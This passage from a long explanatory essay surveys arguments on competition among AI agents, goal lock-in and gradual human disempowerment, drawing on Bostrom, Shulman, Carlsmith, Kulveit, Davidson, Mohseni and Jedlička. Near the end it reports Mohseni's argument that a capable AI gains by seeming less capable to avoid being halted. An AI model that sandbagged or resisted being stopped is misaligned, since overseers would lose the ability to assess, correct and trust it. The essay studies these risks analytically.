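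Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a group can lose a competition: it can die out, or it can survive while its share of the world shrinks. The growth example is of the second kind, because the serving systems never lose anything in absolute terms. He still counts this as a disaster, since the faster growers use up resources that could have gone to something better. But for the people being served, a shrinking share need not be a loss. If they went from owning an entire economy to owning a tenth of one a hundred times larger, they would have ten times as much. The danger is that the owners of the other nine-tenths could outbid them, rewrite the law or take what they have.

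Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities and says he doesn't know whether either is the default. Minds structured roughly like human ones might turn out to be the most efficient, if an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He is arguing against the assumption that evolution will keep producing things people value because it has done so before.

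### Copied minds acting as one

Bostrom's uploads are individuals who can refuse to cooperate. Shulman asks what would happen if competition favoured minds that didn't refuse. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related copies, each willing to let the group delete it in pursuit of their shared aims. Worker ants are the closest comparison in nature.

Uploads' willingness to be deleted would be worth a great deal of money. People work much better when rested than when tired or bored. The owner of an uploaded accountant could save her state at her sharpest, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete it when the job was done. If she handled ten cases an hour at her best but averaged five an hour over a full day, this would double the output of the same hardware. The owner could also train a thousand copies, each by a different method, then keep the best performer and copy her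 for the next round. Uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

In a competitive market, the willing copies would then drive out the others. Computing power goes to the highest bidder, so its rent rises to roughly what the most productive mind can earn with it. If a superorganism can earn $10 an hour from a machine and a self-concerned upload can earn $9, the rent approaches $10 and the upload can no longer afford the machine it needs to exist.

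A country could ban such practices, but it would grow more slowly than countries that didn't. As an example of what might follow, Shulman describes two powers with weapons that would let either destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each member of a population of individuals would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be little worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because new hardware could soon replace the lost members. It would need fewer than four doublings to recover from a tenth of its former size. It could therefore make threats that a country of individuals could not.

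Copying minds would also give a superorganism unusual control over its members' values. Its leaders could test a saved mind thoroughly, run a billion copies for an hour each and replace them before their loyalties changed. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of such copies. Limiting the inspectors to short public messages and resetting them regularly would keep them from taking military secrets home. A dictatorship could use the same technique to create one unfailingly loyal police officer for every resident.

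Shulman's argument depends mostly on minds being easy to copy, which is already true of AI agents, even though nobody has uploaded a human mind. A company can start a thousand copies of one model, keep the best answer and shut down the rest, without having to persuade them first. The copies may not share an aim, however. The department agents in the city budget could all run on one model and still bid against each other, because each has different instructions. The larger change is that agents can't effectively refuse work, as the Sumerian scribe could have, because an agent that refuses can be replaced in seconds with a copy that complies.

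### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith thinks human values are not necessarily doomed just because human workers are slow. Human labour will probably become uncompetitive in almost every job, he argues, but AI systems could still do that labour on behalf of human values, as a security guard protects children on behalf of the parents who value them. He asks whether the values themselves would be a handicap even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

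He distinguishes this from ordinary races that hurt everyone. For example, two cities might both close libraries to fund tax cuts for the same employer, though both would rather keep them open. Neither city wants this race, so a treaty would solve the problem, but such treaties are hard to arrange.

A standard argument, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, holds that good values don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. The agent can gain resources by any means a ruthless competitor uses, then use them for different ends. In the growth example, the serving systems would grow by 10% per period and keep their 99% share for as long as they reinvested everything. After 100 periods they would hold about two and a half times what they would have held at 9% growth.

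The people alive during those 100 periods would get nothing, so the systems would fail the test of benefit for them. Worse, if the serving systems then went back to spending, the competition would start again from 99 to 1. Saving now and spending later works only if something ends the competition in the meantime. Otherwise, the serving systems must put off serving forever, and nobody could tell them apart from their rivals.

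The assumption also fails against a competitor that wants only growth. In Carlsmith's example, agents compete to settle the galaxies, and one burns an entire galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would not do the same. A treaty wouldn't help, because the first agent expands for its own sake, not to keep up with rivals. More ordinary values can also be a disadvantage. An honest agent gives up the gains from lying, one that protects people has to defend bodies that are easy to hurt, and one that stops to consider whether its plan is right loses time.

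Carlsmith admits that he chose the growth-only agent to create a problem, which he calls "a little cheat-sy". Competition might never produce such an agent, but it does push in that direction, because an agent that comes to value money or influence for its own sake no longer loses anything by hoarding it. A city's budget system might first win contracts with neighbouring cities to lower costs for its own residents, and later treat winning contracts as a goal in itself.

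He also warns against assuming that a world shaped by growth alone would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any sufficiently intelligent mind, though nobody knows whether it does. Cooperation might survive because it benefits those who cooperate, but kindness to the weak seems less likely to last. He tentatively thinks that the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition, at least where growth-only values are concerned, and that this restraint is frightening too.

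### What could stop the race

In the growth example, a tax would be enough to stop the systems that reinvest everything from gaining share. If governments took a tenth of their gains, these systems would also grow by 9%, and their share would stay at 1%. The tax would take only 0.01% of the world's holdings in the first period. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because modules and mindless machines can do useful work for people.

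He considers the objection that no tax is needed because people who value art and leisure can pay for them. But each person might leave it to others to pay, and powerful competitors might steal from those who did. People who value art and leisure might also have heirs who don't.

A country that imposes the tax alone grows more slowly than its untaxed rivals, so the table also applies to countries. Governments that expect to be overtaken may drop the tax long before that happens. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself.

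Assadi's version of the argument allows more ways to avoid the outcome. He defines an evolutionary future as one where competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though it need not be a bad one. Any of three conditions might prevent such a future.

A world government with a monopoly on force could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. No such government has ever existed, but for most of history the technology to run one didn't exist.

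Independent groups sometimes restrain themselves without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced these rules themselves, which they could do because they could see each other's boats. AI systems might be harder to watch. For example, entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking software for a nuclear inspection, and the winning program would have certified objects containing very little fissile material as warheads.

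**Defensive advantage.** If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a group can live as it likes while others outgrow it. For example, the sea once protected some hunter-gatherers from the spread of farming because they lived on remote islands. The falling share in the table would hardly matter to a city with strong defences. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, though Carlsmith is wary of such confidence.

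Assadi argues that it is difficult to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were absent. If so, the chance of such a future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He supplies no numbers. For illustration only, values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.21. Adding a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover would come first would lower this to about 0.19.

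The formula is useful mainly for showing what an optimist has to believe. Being 79% sure of each condition is enough to get below 1%, since 0.21³ is about 0.009. This may require more confidence than it seems to, because the second and third figures are conditional, and a world that has already failed to form a government or keep its treaties may have deeper problems that make the next safeguard less likely too. The premise can also fail in the optimist's favour. If there were an even chance that unrestrained competition led somewhere people would have chosen anyway, 0.21 would fall to about 0.1 and would no longer be a lower bound.

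Prevention also has dangers. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a worldwide tyranny would have no free neighbours to make it look bad and no competitors to punish it for stagnating. Bostrom grants that a singleton could become a permanent, global oppressor. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising. This seems right, because a bad treaty usually leaves someone outside it who can object.

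### Whether machines would drift further than people

Agents' values can also change, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI makes this problem much worse than it already was. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. He paraphrases them as arguing that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, so powerful AI will probably want something alien and kill us to get it. Hanson objects that by the same reasoning we should fear our human descendants, because culture and selection will change them too.

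The comparison is fair. Human values do drift, and no generation has controlled what its great-grandchildren cared about. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't end this drift. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that AI aligned only as well as humans are would speed it up.

The usual reply is that biology keeps human values within limits but does not do the same for machine values. People in every culture get hungry, feel pain and raise children, and a set of values that ignored these facts would be unlikely to last. Suppose that values move one step at random each generation. Without limits, they typically end up about 10 steps from where they began after 100 generations, and about 100 steps away after 10,000. If biology limits them to 10 steps in either direction, they stay within that range however many generations pass. Machine values might have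 no limits, or have them in places that people would hate.

Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes people very pliable too. One could add that AI systems learn from human writing and will at first do jobs people used to do, which should keep their values fairly close to ours for a while. A reader of his essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and most want friendly ones. People likewise still decide which AI systems to develop and release, which gives them some protection as long as they keep making those decisions.

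Hanson also doubts that the speed of AI matters, because he would measure change by how much the minds involved live through rather than by calendar time. But calendar time is what matters to people living alongside fast machines. In his book on uploads, he suggests that a typical upload might live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. A council that meets monthly could not supervise agents whose outlook changed as much between meetings as Europe's did from one medieval century to the next.

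The dispute over pliability leaves out another difference between human and machine drift. If residents' values drift and the budget agents follow them, what counts as service changes, but the system still serves the people who live there. If only the agents' values drift, the system can end up serving nobody in the city.

### Holding goals still

Whatever makes machine values easy to alter may also make them easy to restore. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could allow institutions to hold almost any goal steady for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. In their usage, lock-in happens when something important about the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled.

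The argument starts with storage. The Bible's writers left a text, but nobody can ask them about a new technology. An institution with advanced AI could store a whole mind that had spent years learning what the founders meant, and consult it about each new case. Digital copies can also be extremely accurate. If each of three copies of a record has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong at that point about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million. Keeping the copies on different continents protects the record from being lost in a single earthquake or fire.

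Perfect storage doesn't stop drift, because an agent has to learn in order to act, and learning can change its goals even when every bit is correct. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose ways to check the agents:

- The institution could regularly return each agent to an earlier, well-tested state.
- For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them differently and let them debate.
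- Less experienced copies could supervise agents that had learned a great deal, and block any catastrophic action.
- Many agents with slightly different backgrounds could vote, so that random changes cancelled out.

Voting faces the same difficulty as Condorcet's jury, because an argument that moves every copy in the same direction also moves the majority. Briefing the copies in different orders would expose some of these cases, though probably not all. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid, though they admit they can't rule out every source. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

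Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't answer the argument from competition. In the growth example no system's goal drifted, so better copying would have changed nothing. Better copying might even strengthen selection, since the fastest-growing systems could pass on their values without error. They avoid this problem by assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and let it defend itself. Such an institution could use slow, expensive checks, because it could stop anyone from using faster systems that lack those checks. This kind of lock-in therefore first requires something very like Bostrom's singleton.

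### Why a stable goal need not be a good one

Error correction also preserves mistakes. If a city had locked in the goal of building houses and left out water, a vote among a thousand identical copies would still have favored houses. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but traditional religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability, and with the methods they describe, his religion might have outlasted all the Egyptians who disagreed with it.

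The methods can also treat learning as drift. A council might decide after years of argument that its old treatment of disabled residents was cruel. An agent that followed the argument would differ from its original version, and a supervisor loyal to that version might reset it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques would block good changes as well as bad ones. An institution that feared drift enough could ban troublesome arguments, or halt philosophy altogether, and so preserve even incoherent values.

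They also describe a better use of stability, which is to fix the procedure and leave the conclusions open. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Forethought's *Better Futures* also lists explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep options open. In the city, the agents would permanently protect the council's power to change their instructions, and their contracts with suppliers would expire before the next election, so neither roads nor buses would be locked in.

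This would do more for responsiveness than for endorsement. Agents could protect every vote and still influence voters by writing the summaries they read beforehand. To also protect reflection, the city would have to decide which influences on its residents' opinions were legitimate. Any rule it fixed would itself be a value that later residents might want to change.

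## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

A council can control its agents by changing their instructions. Residents have a different kind of power over the council, which they rarely think about, because it needs their work. It relies on thousands of them to teach the children, drive the buses and mend the pipes, so it can't ignore them for long. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of what is good about modern institutions rests on this dependence, and that AI could end it even if no AI tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and they expect it to affect the economy, culture and the state together.

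Their case consists of six claims:

1. Governments, markets and cultures respond to what people do and broadly give them what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and shopping, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
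4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe.

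Few people would dispute that institutions now depend on human work. The argument rests mostly on the claim that people who do less of the work will have less influence. Its most frightening conclusion also requires that people keep losing influence until they have almost none.

### Explicit and implicit steering

Explicit steering is action people take to change an institution's course, such as voting, choosing one shop over another, or going on strike. Implicit steering requires no such intention. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and literate, even if no voter ever mentions hospitals or schools. A ministry that plans something cruel needs officials to carry it out, and some will stall, leak the plan or resign.

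The explicit kind can depend heavily on the implicit kind. Bus drivers strike on purpose, but the strike hurts only because the buses stop. If the buses drove themselves, the drivers would lose their wages without disrupting service. Votes depend less on people's work, because the law gives a vote its force whether or not the voter has a job. But somebody has to carry out the law, and if AI agents do the work of officials and police officers, a vote has only as much effect as those agents' instructions allow.

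Nobody has seen a large society run without human labour and thought, so it is hard to tell how far institutions serve people because they need them. A sceptic could argue that institutions serve people mainly because of laws and elections, and experience so far wouldn't refute that.

### Who directs the money

Kulveit and colleagues report that labour receives about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most income therefore goes to people for working, and most production has to please a human buyer.

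Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may break this pattern because it could do the new tasks too. Firms that were slow to adopt AI would lose business to their competitors. Workers and employers might also stop paying for long training if they expected AI to be able to do the job before the training ended, which would leave people even less able to compete with it.

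Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share "remarkably stable", which is too generous. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These businesses produce only about three-quarters of GDP, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 60%. AI can't explain most of a decline that began decades ago, and an economist cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) says even the recent surprising gains in productivity predate AI. But the decline shows that workers can lose about 13 points of income share over 65 years while the economy still produces mainly for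 human consumers.

How much influence people lose when wages shrink depends on who controls the rest of the income. Let L be labour's share of income, and let h be the share of capital income (profits, rent and interest) whose use people really decide. If workers decide how to spend their wages, people direct

L + (1 − L)h

of all income.

| Labour's share (L) | People direct, if h = 0.9 | If h = 0.6 | If h = 0.3 |
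|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If people direct 90% of capital income (h = 0.9), a fall in labour's share from 60% to 10% lowers the share of all income they direct only from 96% to 91%. If h is 0.3, the same fall lowers it from 72% to 37%. Each percentage point of income that moves from wages to capital reduces the share people direct by 1 − h of a point. The economic dispute therefore depends more on whether owners keep deciding how their capital income is used than on how many jobs disappear.

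Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the best case that institutions would still serve people even if they no longer needed their work. If AI systems own nothing, the income that once went to wages goes to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for people to give up ownership, because an owner can let AI agents make money without ever checking on them and still own the proceeds.

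Kulveit replied with the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the Middle Ages the king had a real say in what his customs officers collected, and he could spend the money. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he no longer decides how it is spent. An owner whose agents pick the investments, vote the shares and write the annual report could gradually end up in the same position, and h would fall even though the owner still legally held all the shares.

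Kulveit added that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital need the state more than workers do. Another participant in the exchange explained that someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension might.

One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. The objection is fair, because it shows that power doesn't always slip away unnoticed. But it offers owners little reassurance, since those kings lost even though they noticed and fought back.

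Davidson is probably right that nothing forces h down quickly, but h can be high even when a few people hold most of the power. If a single family owned all the capital and kept firm control of it, h would be 1, as Davidson accepts. Yet for a resident who owns nothing, it may make little difference whether the family or its agents decide. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power even though AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

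### Culture without human carriers

Ideas have always depended on people to spread. A belief that left its followers too sick or poor to raise children tended to lose followers, and this set rough limits on what a culture could become. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that these limits would loosen once a group no longer needed productive members to prosper. AI systems might also write most songs and news and keep many people company. Ideas could then spread from machine to machine, and on to people, whether or not they benefited anyone.

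Davidson answered that people would still choose what to watch. If they have the money, demand comes from them, and those who choose things that help them flourish will visibly do better and attract imitators. Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which often influence political argument on the American right though the people running them have almost no economic power.

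A commenter made the more hopeful point that AI would make wit plentiful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it, perhaps because nobody on its own side was as witty. Even if 99% of the machines producing culture produced work in favor of giving AI more power, and only 1% produced work in favor of people, the 1% might still produce enough good material to fill anyone's evenings. Readers could then choose the side they found more appealing. This seems right about entertainment, but it helps less if the machines also determine what each reader sees first.

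*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites as evidence that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions. Researchers still disagree about how large those effects are, so the claim that culture comes first is more a reasonable guess than an established fact.

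### A state that needs fewer citizens

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and administrators. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gives governments a reason to listen to them, and that a state with AI officials, AI police and revenue from AI firms could manage without most people's cooperation. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to states that live on oil income, and urges governments to tax AI while they still have an incentive to do so.

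Elections could continue throughout. Politicians might pass every law themselves while AI systems advised them what to pass, drafted the text and explained existing law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, treats politics as the remedy, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A government could use that power early to good effect. But the power to vote does not ensure that lawmakers understand what they are voting on, as with the councillors who had one evening to read a nine-hundred-page budget.

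Davidson doubts that the people at the very top would lose control. By his count, a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. He thinks that if their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn of the danger in time to make a deal. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it.

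He argues that the US government's agents could either serve the state as such, which may leave every office-holder approving decisions that nobody in office made, or serve the president personally, which would turn the republic into a dictatorship that citizens and officials would both fight. This leaves out a third option, in which different agents answer to different offices that check one another, much as Evans and colleagues propose. It is unclear whether this arrangement would last, but constitutions have often avoided having to choose between the first two.

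### How a loss in one spreads to the others

A firm that earns more by using AI can spend some of the extra money on lobbying for lighter rules and on stories that make those rules look sensible. If the public comes to see human judgement as slow and amateurish, it will object less when AI agents replace officials. A government that needs the AI firms' taxes has less reason to restrain them.

A simple calculation shows how much these links could matter. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence over the economy by 10 points, with no direct effect on culture or the state, and each point lost in one domain causes a further loss of 0.3 points in each of the other two. In total, people lose about 13.5 points in the economy and 5.8 in each of the other domains. If the figure is 0.5 instead of 0.3, each round of losses is as large in total as the one before, so the losses keep accumulating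 without limit.

But the links would spread a gain of 10 points in the same way as a loss. Davidson raises this point, saying it was unclear to him why the three domains, which start out serving people, shouldn't keep one another good. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could go in either direction. His greatest fear was that the winning idea would be to hand AI as much power as possible as quickly as possible. The argument therefore depends on culture, where the evidence is weakest.

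*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates the joint decline, with human capacities eroding at assumed rates of 8% and 9% a year. A capacity that shrinks by 8% a year falls to about a twelfth of its size in thirty years, so the simulated collapse follows from the assumed rates and is not evidence for them. The paper's more useful idea is that governments rush emergency relief to a collapsing industry, but nobody deals with a slow loss of influence because it never becomes an emergency.

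### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy and of decisions, but they may live as well as before or better. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent form of relative disempowerment, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to recover their influence.

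The relative kind can turn into the absolute kind through goods whose supply is fixed, such as land. People with a twentieth of an economy that has grown a hundredfold can still buy more machine-made goods than ever. But if the agents with the rest of the money also want land, people who have to bid for it will get roughly a twentieth of it. People who already own land can count on keeping it only while the law protects their title, so their comfort again depends on the state.

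This also explains why people disagree about how bad the prospect is. Someone who cares mostly about consumption may be content with a twentieth, but someone who wants a say in what the rest is used for would lose nearly everything.

### What dependence buys

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, formally models part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI acts as if it had a goal of its own, and it works at full capacity only if people receive enough to keep their labour and infrastructure going. Otherwise it achieves only a fraction θ of its full output, where θ ranges from 0, if the AI depends on people completely, to 1, if it can do without them.

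If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people in the model need a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people gains the fraction 1 − θ of its full output by cooperating with them, so it will never give up more than that share. If a fifth is also enough to keep human labour going, people can stay as well off as before only while θ is below 0.8. More capable AI doesn't change this limit unless it also becomes more independent, and Mohseni assumes that it does.

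People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI's output. The AI's dependence on people and the damage they can do must then together exceed the fifth that people need. But the damage matters as a share of what the AI produces. People who can destroy 10 units of output can destroy half of what an AI produces if it produces 20 units, but 1% if it produces 1,000.

In the model, the AI's dependence on people also isn't enough to ensure that it treats them well. An AI that bargains hard enough gives people only what keeps them working. If a tenth of the resources is enough for that, and people would get even less if bargaining broke down, they end up with about 62% of their former well-being in this example, although the AI can produce nothing without them. The farmers whose grain the Sumerian scribe recorded may have been in a similar position.

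Suppliers also have to be hard to replace. If several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls the supply of chips might therefore keep its leverage until AI hardly needs anyone, while everyone else depends on how that group treats them, as in the case of the family that owns everything.

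Once θ reaches 1 and people can't do much damage, only the AI's care for people can keep them as well off as before. How much it must care depends on what it could do with the resources people use. If the value it could get from those resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them, the care required approaches perfection. If people's use of the resources becomes more productive just as fast, the care required levels off below perfection. Davidson's world of rich owners and well-behaved agents is easier to sustain in the second case.

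Mohseni argues that law doesn't make care unnecessary, because somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If an AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's care. Suppose caring systems set aside 20% of their resources for people, uncaring ones keep everything, and systems that keep more grow faster. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30% of their holdings, the expected penalty is 15%, less than the extra 20% they keep, so they spread. If the inspectors confiscate half, the expected penalty is 25% and a few uncaring systems can't spread. But if the inspectors come from the same population of AI systems, inspection becomes less reliable as uncaring systems spread.

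The model treats AI as a party with its own goal. Davidson would say this is just the familiar problem of misalignment. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the controller's care is what matters.

### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these accounts are too deterministic because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects it, and so present society as mostly passive while technology changes it.

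The earlier calculation shows why the omission matters. Suppose people resist in each domain and regain half a point for every point they are still missing. A direct loss of 10 points in the economy then leads to a total loss of about 7.4 points there and 1.9 in each of the other two domains, compared with 13.5 and 5.8 when nobody resists.

Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, though he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. He sees early signs of something similar in recent hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. People whose living depends on the AI industry could form a bloc to defend it, and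 people who lost their work to it could form another to oppose it.

He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union's strong labour protections might reduce the harm from job losses, and the Communist Party might slow or redirect AI in China. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe as global could therefore stall in some places and move faster in others. But the systems that moved faster might then put pressure on the rest, as in the race between cities.

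Jedlička's most original suggestion is that people may react before the technology arrives. Just as depositors who believe a rumour can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money, people who expect overwhelmingly powerful AI could cause a political break that changes or stops its development. He calls this a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress escapes human control.

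Kulveit and colleagues' paper predates this critique but contains an answer to it. People resisting in one domain rely on their strength in others, so pressure in one domain weakens resistance elsewhere. Strikers need savings, and a protest movement needs a public that hears about it and police who might refuse to fire. In the calculation, the half point that people regain therefore shrinks as their losses grow. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues more or less assume that security forces with AI would hold off a revolution. He has a point, because so much depends on when the revolution happens.

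Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Screenwriters can strike because studios need scripts. In Mohseni's model, people who can still halt the move to independent AI will do so whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off, even if both sides would have been better off going ahead under a binding promise. So the best time to get such a promise is while people can still threaten to stop. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest during the transition, and Kulveit and colleagues' answer is strongest after it.

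Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the order it attacked. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, since they have never faced anything that could outthink them. A smooth slide seems unlikely for the reasons he gives, but a violent and uneven course could still lead to the same outcome.

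### Which test fails first

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. The test of responsiveness measures the capacity to reset goals, which is probably the first to fail. People seldom ask an institution to do something it has strong reasons not to do, so they can lose the ability to make it comply long before they try.

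Every ministry and company began with aims that people gave it, so institutions would for years keep passing a test of whether their aims came from people. But passing would become less and less informative about whether they still serve people, because as AI agents take over the work, they pursue whatever the institution already rewards, including poor proxies for its aims.

Benefit might last longest. In relative disempowerment, people could grow richer every year while their influence shrank, and most would reasonably judge that the system was serving them. Their endorsement would also stay high, but it would become weaker evidence that the system served them as AI systems produced more of the culture that shapes people's opinions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with Claude, links individual conversations to this larger process.

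Whether people would notice in time is disputed. Davidson thinks slowness is an advantage, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that people may not notice small decreases in control until they have already ceded authority, and adds that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to detect.

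Mohseni also argues that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by seeming less capable, whatever its attitude to people. Under the model's assumptions, when concealment is easy and hard to detect, tests stop revealing capability just when people need them to. An AI that cares about people may also prefer not to be stopped, so concealment isn't a sign of bad intentions.

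People would notice mass unemployment, but as Jedlička observes, what the public comes to blame for layoffs may matter more than what caused them. A government could respond to the anger with payments generous enough to restore everyone's income but not their influence. Official statistics report labour's share every quarter, but figures on who owns capital can't be used to tell who decides how to use it. To estimate h, someone would have to watch owners, councils and ministers try to overrule their agents, and count how often anything changed.

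## What earlier changes in society show

The arguments from competition and from dependence apply to the past as well as the future. If competition can override what people want, it should have done so before AI. If institutions serve people because they need people, then institutions that needed people less should have served them worse. The spread of farming provides evidence about the first claim, states that live on oil provide evidence about the second, and the business corporation provides a little evidence about both. This evidence is not experimental, because farms and oil fields were not assigned at random.

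### The spread of farming

Over roughly the last 12,000 years, nearly everyone's ancestors switched from foraging to farming. This is Assadi's main historical example of the kind of competition that could produce an evolutionary future. Farming produced more food per acre, so farming societies could feed more people and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

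A sicker population can outgrow a healthier one if its women give birth more often. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) reviews evidence that the main change was a shorter gap between births, which more than made up for any rise in deaths. As an invented example, suppose a woman has children for 20 years. With a birth every four years she has five, and if 40% of them grow up, two reach adulthood and the population stays level. With a birth every three years she has about 6.7 on average. Even if only 35% of those grow up, an average of 2.33 reach adulthood, and the population grows almost fivefold in ten generations.

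Wells and Stock suggest that the population growth and the poor health had a common cause. A body has only so much energy, and people in settled villages had more infections and a narrower diet. If more energy went into fighting disease and bearing children, less remained for growing tall. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes this combination among early farmers in the central Mediterranean, whose bodies were smaller while their numbers rose.

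Most of the evidence for worse health comes from comparing the skeletons of foragers with those of early farmers. Archaeologists look for short stature, defects in tooth enamel, and small holes in the skull or the roofs of the eye sockets. Work in the 1980s found that height usually fell and bone disease rose when farming arrived. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later studies have largely confirmed this, although height held steady or rose slightly in a few places. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found impaired growth, then a gradual recovery that took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

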